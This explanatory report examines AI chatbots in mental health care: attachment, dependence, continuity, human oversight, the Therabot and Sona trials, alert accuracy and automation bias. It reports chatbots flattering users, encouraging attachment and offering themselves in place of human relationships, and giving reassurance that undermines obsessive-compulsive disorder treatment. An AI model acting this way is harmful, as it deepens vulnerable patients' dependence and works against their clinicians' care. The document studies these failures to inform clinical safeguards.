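In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models for behaviour that encourages attachment, such as flattery, claims of emotion and offering themselves in place of human relationships. They started from real users' messages to ChatGPT, and kept or rewrote those that had led older models to misbehave. Grok-3 failed 67.3% of the checks, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. But across all 26 models, the failure rate on replacing human relationships was still 63%. More capable models weren't reliably better, so a buyer can't infer good conduct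 from a high score on general benchmarks.

### Dependence and withdrawal from other people

*Governance-ready AI in mental health* (Balcombe, De Leo and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who, for weeks, consults a chatbot before every decision, calls it the only one who understands, and keeps postponing contact with their clinician. Each of the chatbot's replies might pass a safety test on its own. The example is only an illustration, and nobody has yet validated the warning signs the paper proposes.

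Some of the best longitudinal evidence comes from a four-week study of 981 adults that Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported in 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. By the end, those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

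Chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short run. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, including in a week-long study. But a person could feel better after each conversation and still see fewer friends over time. Researchers would need a much longer study, with patients, to know how common that is.

A therapist can ask how often a patient uses the chatbot and who else they talked to that week. If heavy use comes with cancelled appointments and fewer friends, the therapist has reason to discuss it. Heavy use alone isn't alarming, since someone with panic attacks may practise an exercise every night. Cutting off access suddenly could make things worse, because users can experience an abrupt referral as rejection. Balcombe and colleagues recommend a supported move towards human care.

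### Continuity between sessions

Continuity of care means that treatment stays coherent over time and across providers. A chatbot can sound warm but fail to provide this, for example if it doesn't remember earlier conversations.

A language model doesn't store its conversations with a patient. The surrounding software has to save them, or a summary of them, and add them to the model's input, which is limited in length. Lamm and colleagues had to shorten their treatment programme because the full version was too long for Llama. The counsellors in Iftikhar's study found that models lost track of things a client had said earlier in the same session.

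The invented clinic's privacy rules also make continuity of care harder. If the supplier deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days, a patient who describes her brother's death in January may have to explain it again in March. The clinic could keep a short summary in its own records after the patient has read and corrected it. This would expose much less information than keeping a full transcript.

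The chatbot's advice also has to be consistent with the therapist's. Treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder often asks patients to resist a ritual and tolerate the anxiety. A man who fears he has left the gas on might agree with his therapist to stop asking for reassurance, then ask the chatbot for it at night. The chatbots that Scholich and colleagues tested offered reassurance eight times as often as the therapists did. A reply such as "I'm sure it's off" could undo a week of treatment. The therapist therefore needs a way to tell the chatbot what to avoid, and should test whether it complies.

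Continuity of care breaks most easily when the AI hands a patient over to a person. One practitioner in Iftikhar's study said that the distressed client whom the model turned away should ideally have gone directly to someone with more training. If the system only shows a telephone number, the patient has to make the call and explain everything again. In a good handover, the service tells the patient who will call and when, and gives that person a summary so that the patient doesn't have to start again.

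### When the model changes or the service closes

A chatbot's personality can change suddenly while its name stays the same. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users after protests, some from people who had grown attached to it. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT has so many users that this is still a large number of people.

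A therapist who is leaving tells patients in advance and helps them prepare, and a clinic can do the same before it changes AI models. Its contract should let it stay on the current version until staff have tested the next one, ideally with long conversations as well as single messages. It shouldn't keep an old model forever, though, because a newer one may be safer.

Sometimes a whole service closes, as when Woebot Health shut down its therapy chatbot on 30 June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration. Alotaibi and Sas see the closure as a sign of the tension between clinical innovation, regulation and commercial survival. Woebot used scripted replies and had published trials, so a clinic can lose even a cautious product with evidence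 behind it.

### Checks the clinic can run

| Check | How to do it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance over time | Give patients the same short questionnaire about the chatbot and about their therapist, after two weeks and then monthly | The chatbot's score rises while the therapist's falls |
| Dropout | Count everyone who started, and ask a sample of those who stopped why they did | The supplier reports results only for current users |
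| Completed handovers | Count how many patients who needed a person spoke to one, and how long it took | The supplier counts a displayed phone number |
| Closure plan | Agree on notice, return of records and replacement care before signing | Nobody knows which patients rely on the chatbot |

The alliance scores are misleading without the dropout figures. Suppose 200 patients start and give the chatbot an average of 4.0 out of 5. After three months 80 remain, and their average is 4.4. If those 80 gave it 4.4 from the start, the average rose only because the 120 less satisfied patients, who averaged about 3.7, left. The clinic should compare each patient's later score with their own first one. It also has to ask patients why they stopped, since some of the 120 may have left because they felt better.

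Suppose the chatbot identifies 40 patients in a month who need to talk to someone, and offers each of them a handover to a nurse. If 30 accept and a nurse reaches 22 of them, the handover completion rate is 22 out of 40, or 55%. A supplier might report 100% because the chatbot made an offer to all 40.

A closure plan needs staff time as well as a contract. Ten-minute calls to all 2,000 chatbot users would take 333 hours, or about nine weeks of one nurse's full-time work. With two weeks' notice, which is what GPT-4o's users had, the nurse could reach about 450 of the 2,000. Therapists should record now which patients depend on the chatbot between sessions, so the nurse can start with those who have nobody else to talk to.

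## Choosing a form of human oversight

Human oversight ranges from a clinician deciding whether a patient should use a chatbot to an auditor reading the chatbot's logs a year later. The forms are easiest to tell apart by when the person acts.

| When a person acts | Who it is | What they can catch | What they miss | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | A clinician who assesses the patient | People the tool doesn't suit | Anything that changes later | An appointment per patient | Limbic Care, for patients already in group therapy |
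| Before each output takes effect | A clinician who approves or edits it | Visible errors in a note or message | Omissions, and errors that look plausible | Minutes per output | AI note-taking tools |
| While the tool is running | Someone who watches and can step in | A session that is going wrong | Whatever happens when nobody is watching | Staff for every hour of use | ExpandXR, a form of exposure therapy |
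| After a trigger | Staff who receive an alert | Dangers the filter recognises | Other dangers, and slow harm | False alarms and night cover | Clare R |
| After the event | A reviewer who reads a sample or a log | Common faults | Rare faults, and the chance to help in time | A few hours a month | Woebot's trial, where staff checked chats and session notes |
| Across the whole system | A committee or outside auditor | Unequal performance, unanswered alerts, a bad update | Most problems of individual patients | Data and technical expertise | Vanderbilt's monitoring system for algorithms |

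One form of oversight requires a clinician to assess each patient before they can use a chatbot, as with a prescription. Knox and colleagues proposed this model in *Justice, Vulnerable Populations, and the Use of Conversational AI in Psychotherapy* (2023), a reply to the argument that chatbots would bring therapy to vulnerable people. *Balancing risks and benefits*, a study of clinicians' views, also concluded that chatbots don't suit everyone who seeks treatment and that clinicians should screen for this. But an assessment can go out of date, because a patient who was a good candidate may become manic within a few months. The clinician also has to know the product, and Rahsepar Meadi cites doubts about the competence of clinicians who would prescribe chatbots.

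Having a clinician approve each output suits work that the clinician would otherwise do alone. In internet-based therapy, the time therapists spend reading messages and writing replies limits how many patients they can treat, so Lamm and colleagues tested a language model as a drafting tool. The time saved depends on how carefully the therapist reads each draft. If a reply takes 15 minutes to write, a therapist who checks a draft in five minutes can answer three times as many patients, but one who takes 12 minutes can answer only a quarter more.

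Live monitoring takes the least extra work when a therapist is already present. ExpandXR uses GPT-4 to voice characters in augmented reality, so that first responders with post-traumatic stress can practise facing situations they fear. The therapist watches throughout and can change the intensity or end the scene. When a patient uses a chatbot alone at night, no therapist is present to monitor the conversation.

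Automatic alerts let a small team cover many users. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none met their criteria for contacting the participant. This shows that a team can keep up with alerts during a short study, but it doesn't show whether the alert system missed anyone at risk.

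A committee can ask whether a product suits psychiatric patients at all. *The Problem of Atypicality* (2025) argues that some psychiatric patients may interpret a chatbot's reply very differently from most people. Someone with paranoid beliefs might take "I'm always here" as proof that they are being watched. Because technical fixes don't remove this problem, the paper proposes certifying chatbots for a particular setting and continuing to review the certification.

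### What developers have tried

Olisaeloka and colleagues describe human oversight in only seven of the 21 systems they reviewed. In one of these, ComPeer, the oversight consisted only of researchers staying in touch with participants. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot.

Some of these projects hadn't reached patients, so the gap may be smaller in actual services than in this count. Researchers tested HopeBot, for example, only on simulated users. But it answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance, which illustrates the danger. The review also includes few commercial products, whose makers may have unpublished safeguards.

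Only two of the studies formally monitored adverse events, and none defined what would count as one. If a supplier reports no adverse events, a buyer should ask who monitored for them and what would have counted as one.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot had the closest supervision of any chatbot in the review. Its developers at Dartmouth College started work in 2019 and spent two of the first five years on safety, which included building a model that detects signs of a crisis.

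In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could then continue without prompts for another four.

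Symptoms of all three conditions improved significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot users' depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, their anxiety symptoms by 31% and their concerns about weight and body image by 19%. These percentages include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot, so they overstate its effect if people on the waiting list also got better.

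Users spent an average of about six hours with Therabot, and some turned to it in the middle of the night. They rated their therapeutic alliance with it 3.59 on average, similar to ratings by outpatient therapy patients. On a seven-point scale, they gave it 6.42 for ease of use and 4.90 for similarity to a real therapist.

Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, likened the results to those of the best cognitive therapy with a human. The trial can't establish that similarity because it didn't compare Therabot with human therapy. Heinz and colleagues call for trials against an active control and against a similar amount of in-person therapy. Jacobson and Heinz have a commercial interest because they co-founded Therabot Labs to bring the product into use, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Further trials are under way.

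The Therabot trial tested the chatbot together with the team that supervised it. Hepburn describes this supervision in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*. Clinicians and researchers reviewed Therabot's replies and contacted participants to correct any that were inappropriate. When the crisis model detected danger, a flashing button offered emergency services and crisis lines, and a team member called or texted the participant. Therabot kept talking during this time, even if the participant ignored the button and didn't answer the phone.

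Olisaeloka and colleagues call this arrangement "human in the loop". In the stricter sense it was "human on the loop", because participants could read a bad reply before anyone corrected it.

In the Therabot trial, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot's replies, for example when it gave medical advice. That is one safety intervention for every seven people with access to Therabot. Yet the trial had excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues. So screening at the start didn't remove the need for someone to respond later. At the same rate, the invented clinic's 2,000 chatbot users would need about 283 safety interventions in eight weeks, or 35 a week.

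### What it costs to read everything

About 101 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff had roughly 26,000 replies to supervise. They corrected about one in 2,000, but some of the others may also have been poor. Jacobson said more than 90% of replies from earlier versions followed best practice, so up to one in ten didn't. The correction rate may have been much lower because Therabot had improved by the time of the trial, or because staff contacted participants only about the worst replies.

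If the clinic's 2,000 users wrote as much, they would receive 520,000 replies. Reading them all at 15 seconds each would take about 2,170 hours, which is full-time work for more than seven people over eight weeks. Olisaeloka and colleagues also doubt that anyone can review every reply in a real service, and suggest using filters to select conversations for people to read.

A random sample takes much less time to review but often misses rare faults. If one reply in 2,000 is dangerous, a sample of 500 has only a 22% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the clinic would need to read about 6,000 replies, which would take 25 hours. A much smaller sample is enough to find common faults. If one reply in 20 gives unfounded reassurance, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include an example.

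### Limbic Care and Clare R

Limbic Care's developers added the chatbot to existing treatment. Patients in NHS group therapy used it between sessions for eight to ten weeks to do exercises their therapists had set. A comparison group used a workbook. Clinicians monitored the conversations for harmful replies. Every user already had a therapist, so staff who spotted a problem knew whom to tell.

Clare R's users in Germany signed up by themselves. The system sends flagged messages to human moderators. When it detects a safety concern, it also directs users to crisis services and blocks further use of the app.

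Therabot's developers chose the opposite policy and let the conversation continue. Jacobson argues that someone who refuses other help should at least keep the support they are willing to use. Blocking stops a chatbot from making a crisis worse, but it may feel like rejection. Olisaeloka and colleagues report no comparison of the two policies. Continuing the conversation is easier to defend when a person is also trying to reach the user, as in the Therabot trial, than when no one is, as on a Friday night at the invented clinic.

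### Matching oversight to risk

The main argument for making oversight stricter as risk rises is that staff time is limited. Time spent approving sleep tips is not available for a patient who has written about an overdose. Staff attention does the most good where errors are likely or serious, and where nobody else would notice them in time.

When software drafts clinical notes, the clinician should approve every note, but nobody needs to watch the software while it writes. The clinician was in the room, so they can compare the draft with what they remember. Their approval matters because a wrong diagnosis could stay in the record for years.

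Self-help exercises need less oversight because a poorly worded breathing exercise does little harm. A filter and occasional review of a sample of outputs are usually enough. But if the exercise includes a free-text box, a user could disclose an overdose there. A tool's usual level of risk is therefore not enough to determine how much oversight it needs, and any chatbot that accepts free text needs a way to bring in a person quickly.

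The right oversight for a risk score depends on what action the score triggers. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that starts outreach automatically while staff review some of the cases afterwards. This would be reasonable for a reminder to book an appointment, but before a call about suicide, a nurse should read the record and decide whether the call makes sense.

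A clinician should lead the treatment of a suicidal patient. The Therabot trial excluded such patients, so its results are not evidence that a chatbot can treat them. A chatbot might still help with an exercise the therapist has chosen, if the therapist can see what happens and someone is available between sessions.

A clinic doesn't have to loosen its oversight as it gains experience. Poursoltan and colleagues stress that more automation isn't always the goal, and that approval by a person may permanently be the right arrangement.

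### The objection from access

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2025) asks "Must there always be a human in the loop?" in its report on AI in mental health care. The main argument against always requiring human oversight is that people without a clinician would lose access to the tool too. Jacobson says the United States averages 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety per available provider. If a provider assessed each of them for half an hour before allowing access to a chatbot, the assessments would take 800 hours, or 20 weeks at 40 hours a week.

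*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* lists people who might benefit in the meantime, such as those waiting for therapy or unable to afford it. A strict oversight rule could also favour the wrong products. Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reports that Therabot is available only in approved studies, while anyone can download other apps marketed as AI therapists. People who can't get a supervised tool may use ChatGPT instead.

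One reply is that the evidence of benefit comes partly from supervised use. In the Therabot trial, a team corrected errors and phoned users in danger. The trial doesn't show how well the same software would work without such a team. Someone is also less likely to notice that a chatbot is harming a person who has no clinician.

Another reply is that chatbots could worsen the shortage of care they are meant to relieve. Rahsepar Meadi cites writers who fear that constantly available chatbots will become a reason to cut human care.

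Supporters of oversight can also point out that it doesn't require one clinician per user. If each alert takes ten minutes to review and 2,000 users produce 43 alerts a week, as estimated earlier for the clinic, one full-time reviewer could handle the alerts from about 10,000 users. Covering every hour of the week takes at least five people, which is too many for one small clinic but feasible for a service that several clinics share. Trained moderators could do the first check and pass serious cases to a clinician.

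The objection is convincing against requiring a clinician to assess every user or approve every reply, at least for low-risk support. It is much weaker against requiring someone to respond to signs of danger. In a study Rahsepar Meadi describes, psychiatrists wanted clinicians to supervise chatbots and also wanted chatbots to serve less critical patients where clinicians are scarce. Both are possible only if clinicians can supervise remotely. Some laws limit this choice by requiring a licensed professional.

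### Monitoring a tool over time

Clinics can begin with what Poursoltan and colleagues call silent deployment. The tool runs on current patients and stores its outputs, but nobody sees or acts on them. A silent run of the clinic's risk model would show how many people the model flags and whether it still misses more of group B. It can't show whether the nurse's calls help, and staff would have to keep asking about suicide in the usual way.

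Once the calls begin, the model's results become harder to interpret. The model was expected to flag 120 of the 200 patients who would come to serious harm. Suppose the calls prevent 30 of those 120 cases. The records will then show harm to 90 flagged patients and 80 unflagged ones, so the model's sensitivity will seem to have fallen from 60% to 53%. A committee that looked only at this figure might abandon the programme, even though the figure fell because the calls prevented harm. Poursoltan and colleagues therefore recommend randomised comparisons where possible. The clinic could also introduce the calls in one team at a time and compare the teams.

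*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring each language-model capability, such as summarising or translating, across all the tools that use it. A conventional risk model learns one task from one group of patients, so a hospital can expect it to get worse as its patients change. A language model, by contrast, wasn't trained for any one clinical task, and several tools may rely on the same capability.

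They imagine a hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft appointment notes and write discharge instructions. Suppose reviewers check 200 outputs of each kind and find missing information in two, three and two of them, respectively. Each number looks too small to mean much on its own, but if all seven errors came from unusually long inputs, the hospital has found a shared fault, and shortening the inputs could fix all three tools. In mental health care, the same fault could affect session notes and the summary a nurse receives when a chatbot hands over a patient.

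Kellogg and colleagues propose using automated checks, including other language models that act as judges, to screen large numbers of outputs, with people reviewing the flagged ones. People would also have to test the judges from time to time. Very risky uses would have separate human oversight. Hospitals would name who must find the cause of a fault, and staff would practise important tasks without AI so that the hospital can switch off a faulty tool.

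This is a proposal, and its list of capabilities is incomplete. A model that summarises discharge letters well might still leave out the most important sentence in a suicidal patient's message. A clinic with a single chatbot would gain little from the approach, while a supplier whose model runs in hundreds of clinics could gain a lot. The clinic's contract could require the supplier to report serious faults that it finds at other clinics.

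### "Governance-ready" systems

Balcombe and colleagues offer a broader standard for generative AI in mental health care, which they call governance-ready. The term sounds like a seal of approval, but it means only that a system's design allows others to evaluate and audit it. They set three groups of conditions:

- **Clinical:** the service checks whether the tool suits each user and has a safe route to human help in a crisis.
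- **Relational:** the chatbot keeps to a limited role and doesn't simply agree with users, and someone monitors how each user's relationship with it changes.
- **Operational:** identifiable people oversee the system, communities have a say over their data, and independent researchers test the safeguards.

The relational conditions address slow harms, such as the growing dependence described earlier, that a filter checking one message at a time would miss.

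Balcombe and colleagues also describe an Australian handbook with 13 questions for anyone introducing such a tool. It covers safeguards including continuous monitoring and a named clinician with veto power. The veto is especially useful because a committee that meets every three months can't stop a harmful update between meetings.

The paper's own example, a system called Eva, shows how far practice is from the standard. The prototype tells users that it isn't human and asks before it stores personal memories. The check on whether it suits a user has been described but not built, and nobody has validated Eva as a whole. The lead author is also Eva's founder. The conditions make a good list of documents to request, but meeting them doesn't show that a chatbot is safe.

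### Decisions for the invented clinic

The clinic's hardest decision is what to do when the chatbot flags a patient at night. Until now, the plan was to tell patients that nobody would see their message before the next working day. The Therabot trial suggests that this isn't enough, since even participants who had passed a screening needed help. The director should share a night service with other clinics or choose a chatbot without free text. Rahsepar Meadi notes that restricting what users can type keeps conversations from getting out of control but makes a chatbot less responsive. If the clinic adds night cover, the nurse's consent script has to change, and it should also mention that staff read a sample of conversations.

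| Decision | Suicide-risk model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Run it silently until the results for both groups are clear | A therapist checks suitability at an ordinary appointment and excludes patients who are suicidal, manic or psychotic |
| Before an output takes effect | A nurse reads the record and decides whether to call | Nobody approves ordinary replies |
| During use | No live monitoring, because the list is monthly | A filter checks every message, and nobody watches live |
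| After a trigger | If the nurse is worried or can't reach a patient, the patient's clinician takes over | The nurse responds during the day and the shared service at night and weekends |
| Later review | A clinician reads the files of patients who came to harm without a flag | A clinician reads 100 random replies a month and several long conversations |
| Whole system | A named clinician can suspend the model, and an outsider audits it yearly | The same clinician can suspend the chatbot, and staff retest it after every update |
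| Staff time for flags | About 5 hours a week, at 20 minutes per patient | About 7 hours a week, at 10 minutes per alert, including alerts the night service handles |
| Reason not to start | The gap in sensitivity between groups may exceed ten points | Nobody can respond to alerts at night |

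## Testing whether human oversight works

The invented clinic now has a nurse who reads alerts, a night service and a clinician who can suspend either tool, but this doesn't show that a patient in danger will get help. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To do that, it needs four things:

- **A signal:** something has to tell staff that a patient or an output needs attention.
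- **A person who notices:** someone has to see the signal while there is still time to act.
- **Independent judgement:** that person has to be able to conclude that the software is wrong.
- **An action that reaches the patient:** a phone call protects nobody if it goes unanswered.

Any of these steps can fail while the others work. A filter can miss an indirect message, staff can leave an alert unread, a nurse can agree with a wrong score, and a patient can ignore an unknown number. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, so the organisation only appears to be in control.

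Few studies track the whole process from an AI system's signal to its effect on the patient. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is either conceptual or relies on controlled studies with mostly artificial checking tasks.

### The Sona study

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports what happened when Sona, a generative chatbot for psychological wellbeing, alerted counsellors to possible suicidal thoughts. The researchers list affiliations with Digital Therapeutics, Inc., a New York company, and the psychiatry department at the University of California, Los Angeles. They describe the alert procedure as Sona's standing protocol, so the study is best read as a provider's account of its own service.

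In April 2026, during the first phase, 624 adults completed the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Its ninth question asks about thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Any answer except "not at all" alerted the counsellors, who then phoned the participant. Sona offered the questionnaire only during staffed hours.

The second phase, in July, had 650 new participants, all with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. Counsellors now worked around the clock on weekdays and could also send text messages. In addition, a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, screened each conversation after it ended and alerted staff to signs of danger. Glasner and colleagues call this "human in the loop", although, as in the Therabot trial, nobody approved the chatbot's replies in advance.

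| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants screened | 624 | 650 |
| Participants with at least one alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26%) |
| Total alerts | 81 | 284 |
| Average time until staff first tried to make contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Participants reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| Participants never reached | 56 | 99 |
| Unreached participants who kept using Sona | 48 | 55 |

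The counsellors responded quickly, and the researchers recorded no lost alerts. But the 11-minute wait ended when staff first tried to make contact, and most participants never replied. For the second phase, Glasner and colleagues could calculate this wait for only 91 of the 284 alerts.

The rise from 31% to 42% also overstates the improvement. Participants in the second phase could set off several alerts over 30 days, and counted as reached if staff got through once. Staff made contact after 98 of the 284 alerts, or 35%, only slightly better than in the first phase. Text messages helped, accounting for 28 of those 98 contacts. Email was much less useful, as only two of the 56 people who were emailed resources in the first phase acknowledged them.

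In the second phase, 55 of the 99 people whom staff couldn't reach kept talking to the chatbot, having 546 more conversations in total. This doesn't show that they were safe, as Glasner and colleagues point out, but it does mean the app could still contact them. The researchers suggest testing whether follow-up questions in the chat would work when phone calls don't.

Of the 75 participants who completed a full suicide-risk interview across both phases, one reported current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. That person had set off an alert at the start of the study, but counsellors couldn't reach them by phone, email or text. A month later they set off another alert and answered by text. The counsellor contacted the county crisis service, which arranged for police to visit. The person denied any intent to die and didn't go to hospital. Nobody knows how many of the people who never replied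 were in similar danger.

Glasner and colleagues also interviewed seven participants about the alerts. The participants appreciated hearing from a person, but several were surprised, including some who remembered reading that a clinician might call. One was uncomfortable giving an emergency contact's number to someone who had called "out of the blue". Another suggested a separate page at sign-up, saying that nobody reads the terms of service.

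Advance notice can also make monitoring less reliable. Some participants may have hidden suicidal thoughts to avoid a call, and some may have ignored the phone because they knew who was calling.

The invented clinic might reach more people than Sona did, because its patients know the staff and have agreed on a number to call, while Sona's participants came from online research platforms. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether contact prevented any harm.

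### How many alerts are real

Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's classifier separately on written dialogues that four clinical experts had labelled. It flagged all 58 dialogues with active suicidal thoughts (100% sensitivity) and only two of the 309 with no sign of a crisis (about 99.4% specificity).

Even with these results, most alerts would be false if active suicidal thoughts are rare. Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations, and 200 of them involve active suicidal thoughts. The classifier would flag all 200, but it would also flag 2 in 309 of the other 99,800, which is about 646 false alarms. Only 200 of the 846 alerts, or 24%, would be real.

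The test included only 309 clear negatives, so the specificity is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval goes down to 97.7%, which would mean more than three times as many false alarms than the point estimate implies.

| | Specificity as measured | Specificity of 97.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 200 | 200 |
| False alarms | 646 | 2,295 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 24% | 8% |
| Staff time at 10 minutes per alert | 141 hours | 416 hours |

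Real conversations could produce more false alarms than either column shows. The 309 dialogues excluded anything ambiguous, such as a weaker warning sign, and real users often write ambiguous things. Some of these false alarms would still be worth reviewing.

The number of missed cases is also uncertain. With only 58 positive dialogues, the true sensitivity could be as low as 93.8%, in which case the classifier would miss about 12 of the 200. Glasner and colleagues looked for missed cases in the study itself and found none, but they searched only the conversations of people who had set off some kind of alert.

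Even if every case were found, staff would still not reach most of the people involved. If the 200 conversations come from 200 people and staff reach 42% of them, 84 people talk to someone and 116 don't.

The other steps reduce the number further. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of the 200, staff open 90% of those alerts in time, and they correctly judge 90% of the ones they open to be urgent. If they then reach 42% of those people, about 65 get help. A perfect classifier would raise this to 68, while reaching 80% of people would raise it to 123. A clinic in this position should spend any extra money on reaching people, although its supplier will probably emphasise detection.

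### Whether anyone notices

An alert is easier to ignore if it doesn't interrupt anyone. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, at neurology clinics in Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The clinics didn't routinely ask every patient about suicide, though some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, carry an increased risk of it.

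A model estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. When the estimate was 2% or higher, the record system randomly chose between two kinds of alert. One was a pop-up that the clinician had to deal with or dismiss, and the other was a line in the patient's summary panel that said "elevated suicide risk score".

| | Pop-up alert | Passive alert |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
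| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up clearly worked better than the passive alert. In the same clinics a year earlier, notes recorded an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk, so the passive alert apparently had no effect. Even with the pop-up, clinicians decided against an assessment in more than half of the visits. When they chose to assess the patient, they documented an assessment only about half the time. Some probably did the assessment without recording it, but a reviewer who has only the record can't tell which ones did.

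The trial was too small to show whether either alert prevented suicide attempts. Veeva's *Clinical Decision Support to Prevent Suicide*, a trial listing for the Vanderbilt model, gives a number needed to screen of 271 for a suicide attempt and 23 for suicidal thoughts. At roughly one attempt for every 271 people flagged, about two of the trial's 561 patients would be expected to attempt suicide. Walsh and colleagues found no attempts in the month after the visits.

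The same figures help explain alert fatigue, in which staff pay less attention to alerts after seeing many unimportant ones. A clinician who responds properly to every alert will nearly always find that the patient isn't about to attempt suicide. The Vanderbilt trial provides little evidence about how soon fatigue sets in, because its 71 clinicians saw an average of only about four pop-ups each in six months. The invented clinic's chatbot would produce about 43 alerts a week, and only about three would be real.

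An alert system can raise many false alarms and still miss most cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. About 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians hadn't noticed because each saw one patient at a time.

Sorting alerts by urgency can reduce the workload without raising the alert threshold, which would miss more people. In 30 of the 71 interviews completed in Sona's second phase, the person reported neither recent suicidal thoughts nor a past attempt. Glasner and colleagues therefore suggest putting the more specific interview questions in the app and phoning immediately only when someone reports current suicidal thoughts. Others could receive safety planning or a referral to their existing therapist. Nobody has tested whether people answer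 those questions as honestly in an app as by phone.

### Whether people can disagree with the software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The nurse at the invented clinic could phone someone who doesn't need a call, or overlook someone because they aren't on the list.

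In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and trainees to each read four children's records and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the records, software underlined relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis.

| Condition | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No software | 66.7% of 42 |
| Software suggested the right diagnosis | 62.5% of 32 |
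| Software suggested the wrong diagnosis | 40.0% of 10 |

The drop in accuracy from 62.5% to 40.0% when the software gave wrong advice is consistent with automation bias, but the lower figure comes from only ten decisions about two children, whose cases may have been harder. Experience seemed to matter, as trainees got none of their four decisions right after wrong advice, while fully trained clinicians got four of six. Participants were about equally confident whether the software was right or wrong.

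One case accidentally tested the same thing. Leroy and colleagues had meant to remove any stated diagnosis from the records, but they missed a sentence saying that this child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not. Only two of the six people who saw its suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who worked without it. The numbers are tiny, but they show that reviewers don't always use the right answer when it is in the record.

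Sánchez describes an experiment outside mental health that found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than a product in use would normally have. The study therefore shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice.

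Software can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another mammography study, ten British readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. If psychiatric staff react similarly, a patient whom the risk model misses could be worse off than if the clinic didn't use it.

Training in how to use AI doesn't reliably prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did.

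Half the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

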